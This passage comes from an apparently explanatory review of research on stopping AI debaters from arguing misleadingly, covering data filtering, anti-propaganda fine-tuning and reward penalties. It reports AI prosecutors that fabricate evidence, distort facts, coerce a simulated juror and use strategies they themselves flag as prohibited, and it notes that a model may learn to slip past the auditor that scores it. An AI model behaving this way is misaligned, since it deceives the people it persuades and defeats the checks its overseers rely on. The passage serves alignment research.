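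Applied naively to a debater's misleading speech, this would mostly find speeches on the same subject. It would be better to target the difference between the misleading speech and a fair version with the same topic and length. The ranking might also show that thousands of examples each contributed a little, which seems likely for a habit learned in pretraining. Deleting the top hundred would then achieve nothing.

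*Alignment Forecasting* (2026), the nearest recent work, describes using AI models to predict from the content of data, before fine-tuning, which data will make a model misaligned, and then removing it. On a set of ordinary chat data, fine-tuning after this filtering added the least misalignment in all four models tested, though the filter tied with a plain classifier on one of them. The comparison included a version that deleted half of the data at random. Any test on arguments should include the same control, because training on less data can reduce a habit by itself.

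### Filtering pretraining data

Cleaning a few hundred debate speeches doesn't remove the vast amount of human argument in pretraining data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested a pretraining filter, though it targeted text about AI rather than rhetoric. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and gave them scenarios in which an AI could behave well or badly. The model trained on unfiltered data chose the bad action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI, which removed about 9% of the documents, reduced this to 31%. Keeping the unfiltered data and adding synthetic documents about AIs behaving well, which made up about 1% of the training text, reduced it to 9%.

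The effects partly survived later training. With a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose badly 34% of the time, while the model trained on good examples did so 9% of the time. A model trained on extra stories of AIs misbehaving also did better than the ordinary one after the same later training. Tice and colleagues suggest that exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away, which is another reason to hesitate before deleting every misleading argument.

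Adding good examples to debate data would take a lot of work. To cut the share of arguments that use the move in the worked case to 7.3% without deleting any, a developer would need another 1,750 arguments that don't use it. AI models could write them, but then the debater would also learn the models' habits.

A pretraining filter for rhetoric would also be harder to build. Tice and colleagues used a list of terms to find text about AI, but no list of terms identifies a misleading argument, and people try to persuade each other in almost every kind of writing. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a filter that removes individual words or word fragments instead of whole documents, which could spare the good parts of a partly misleading argument. The paper tests this filter on dangerous capabilities and only hypothesises that it would work for a model's character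 and tendencies.

### Retraining on calmer texts

Jose and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning can remove rhetorical techniques from a model's writing. They first asked three models to write propaganda and compared the results with human propaganda. All three used more loaded language, exaggeration and appeals to group loyalty than people did. GPT-4o appealed to fear about four times as often as people, while Llama 3.1 used name-calling a third as often. The models were told to write propaganda, so these rates don't show how often they would use the techniques otherwise. But they suggest that reducing the techniques in a training set to an acceptable human rate wouldn't ensure that the model uses them at that rate.

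The team then built pairs of articles on 1,000 subjects, one propagandistic and one neutral, and trained Llama 3.1 in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning imitated only the neutral article. DPO made the neutral article more likely relative to the other. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) did both at once, by adding a comparison to the ordinary imitation loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}} - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y^+)}{\text{odds}(y^-)}\right)$$

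Here $y^+$ is the neutral article, $y^-$ the propagandistic one, $\sigma$ the function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ the weight of the comparison. The odds of a text are its probability divided by one minus that probability. Each trained model was then instructed to write propaganda on 250 new subjects.

| Llama 3.1 | Articles classed as propaganda | Techniques per article |
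|---|---:|---:|
| Before training | 77% | 24.1 |
| DPO | 28% | 5.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14% | 5.7 |
| ORPO | 10% | 1.8 |

GPT-4o still wrote propaganda 99% of the time when told not to, so training did something that instructions could not. The classifier that scored the results had also helped to label the training articles, which could have made the results look better than they were. However, two people checked 50 of the ORPO articles, and one classed 49 as not propaganda while the other classed all 50 that way. The experiment shows that a developer can suppress a recognisable style. It didn't measure whether readers still changed their minds, or whether the neutral articles represented the evidence fairly.

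### Screened demonstrations under reward

Wei and colleagues fine-tuned their two Qwen models on filtered speeches and then rewarded them for persuasion again. From 200 trials set aside for the purpose, they collected 614 speeches by AI prosecutors in which the auditor found no misaligned strategy. They fine-tuned once on the models' own speeches and once on speeches by GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model. The prompt also listed which strategies were acceptable.

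| Fall in misaligned strategies per game, before reward training | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---:|---:|
| List of strategies only | 6.2% | 13.8% |
| List and the model's own clean speeches | 19.2% | 27.2% |
| List and clean speeches by GPT-5.4-mini | 45.1% | 16.4% |

The gains shrank once the models were trained for convictions, although those that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat better than the others. The models sometimes used strategies that the prompt ruled out, even after identifying them as prohibited in their written reasoning.

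Filtering before reward training helps much less than filtering before imitation alone, unless it makes the move so rare that the model never tries it. In the earlier example of a move that earns 0.5 more reward, training multiplied the move's odds by about 148. At that rate, a move that begins at 20% would rise to 97%. After the filter in the worked case, it would begin at 7.3% and still rise to 92%. Even a move that begins at 0.1% would reach 13%.

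Changing the reward worked better. When the researchers subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned strategy that the auditor found in a game, misaligned strategies fell by 57% in the smaller model and 55% in the larger one. They fell by 72% and 61% in models that had first learned from GPT-5.4-mini's clean speeches, so the demonstrations were more useful with a penalty than without one. However, the penalty limited gains in persuasion. With the penalty but no demonstrations, the shift in the juror's belief grew by only about a quarter during training, whereas it more than doubled for the larger model when only persuasion was rewarded.

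Most of the improvement was a drop in coercive moves, such as telling the juror what to believe. Fabrication and distortion were harder to remove, perhaps partly because the penalty was too small. An invented confession that raises the juror's belief by 40 percentage points still yields a net gain after a deduction of 0.3. Because the auditor recorded only whether a strategy appeared, a second invention in the same game added no further penalty. The same auditor measured the final results, so any prosecutor that had learned to evade detection would have appeared to improve, as with the model that learned to say "indeed".

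Teaching the models to recognise fabrication didn't solve this either. During reward training, Wei and colleagues showed them real evidence, invented evidence, real evidence with one detail changed and reworded real evidence, so that length and style wouldn't reveal which evidence was fabricated. The models became nearly perfect at recognising fabrication, but they used almost as many misaligned strategies as before.
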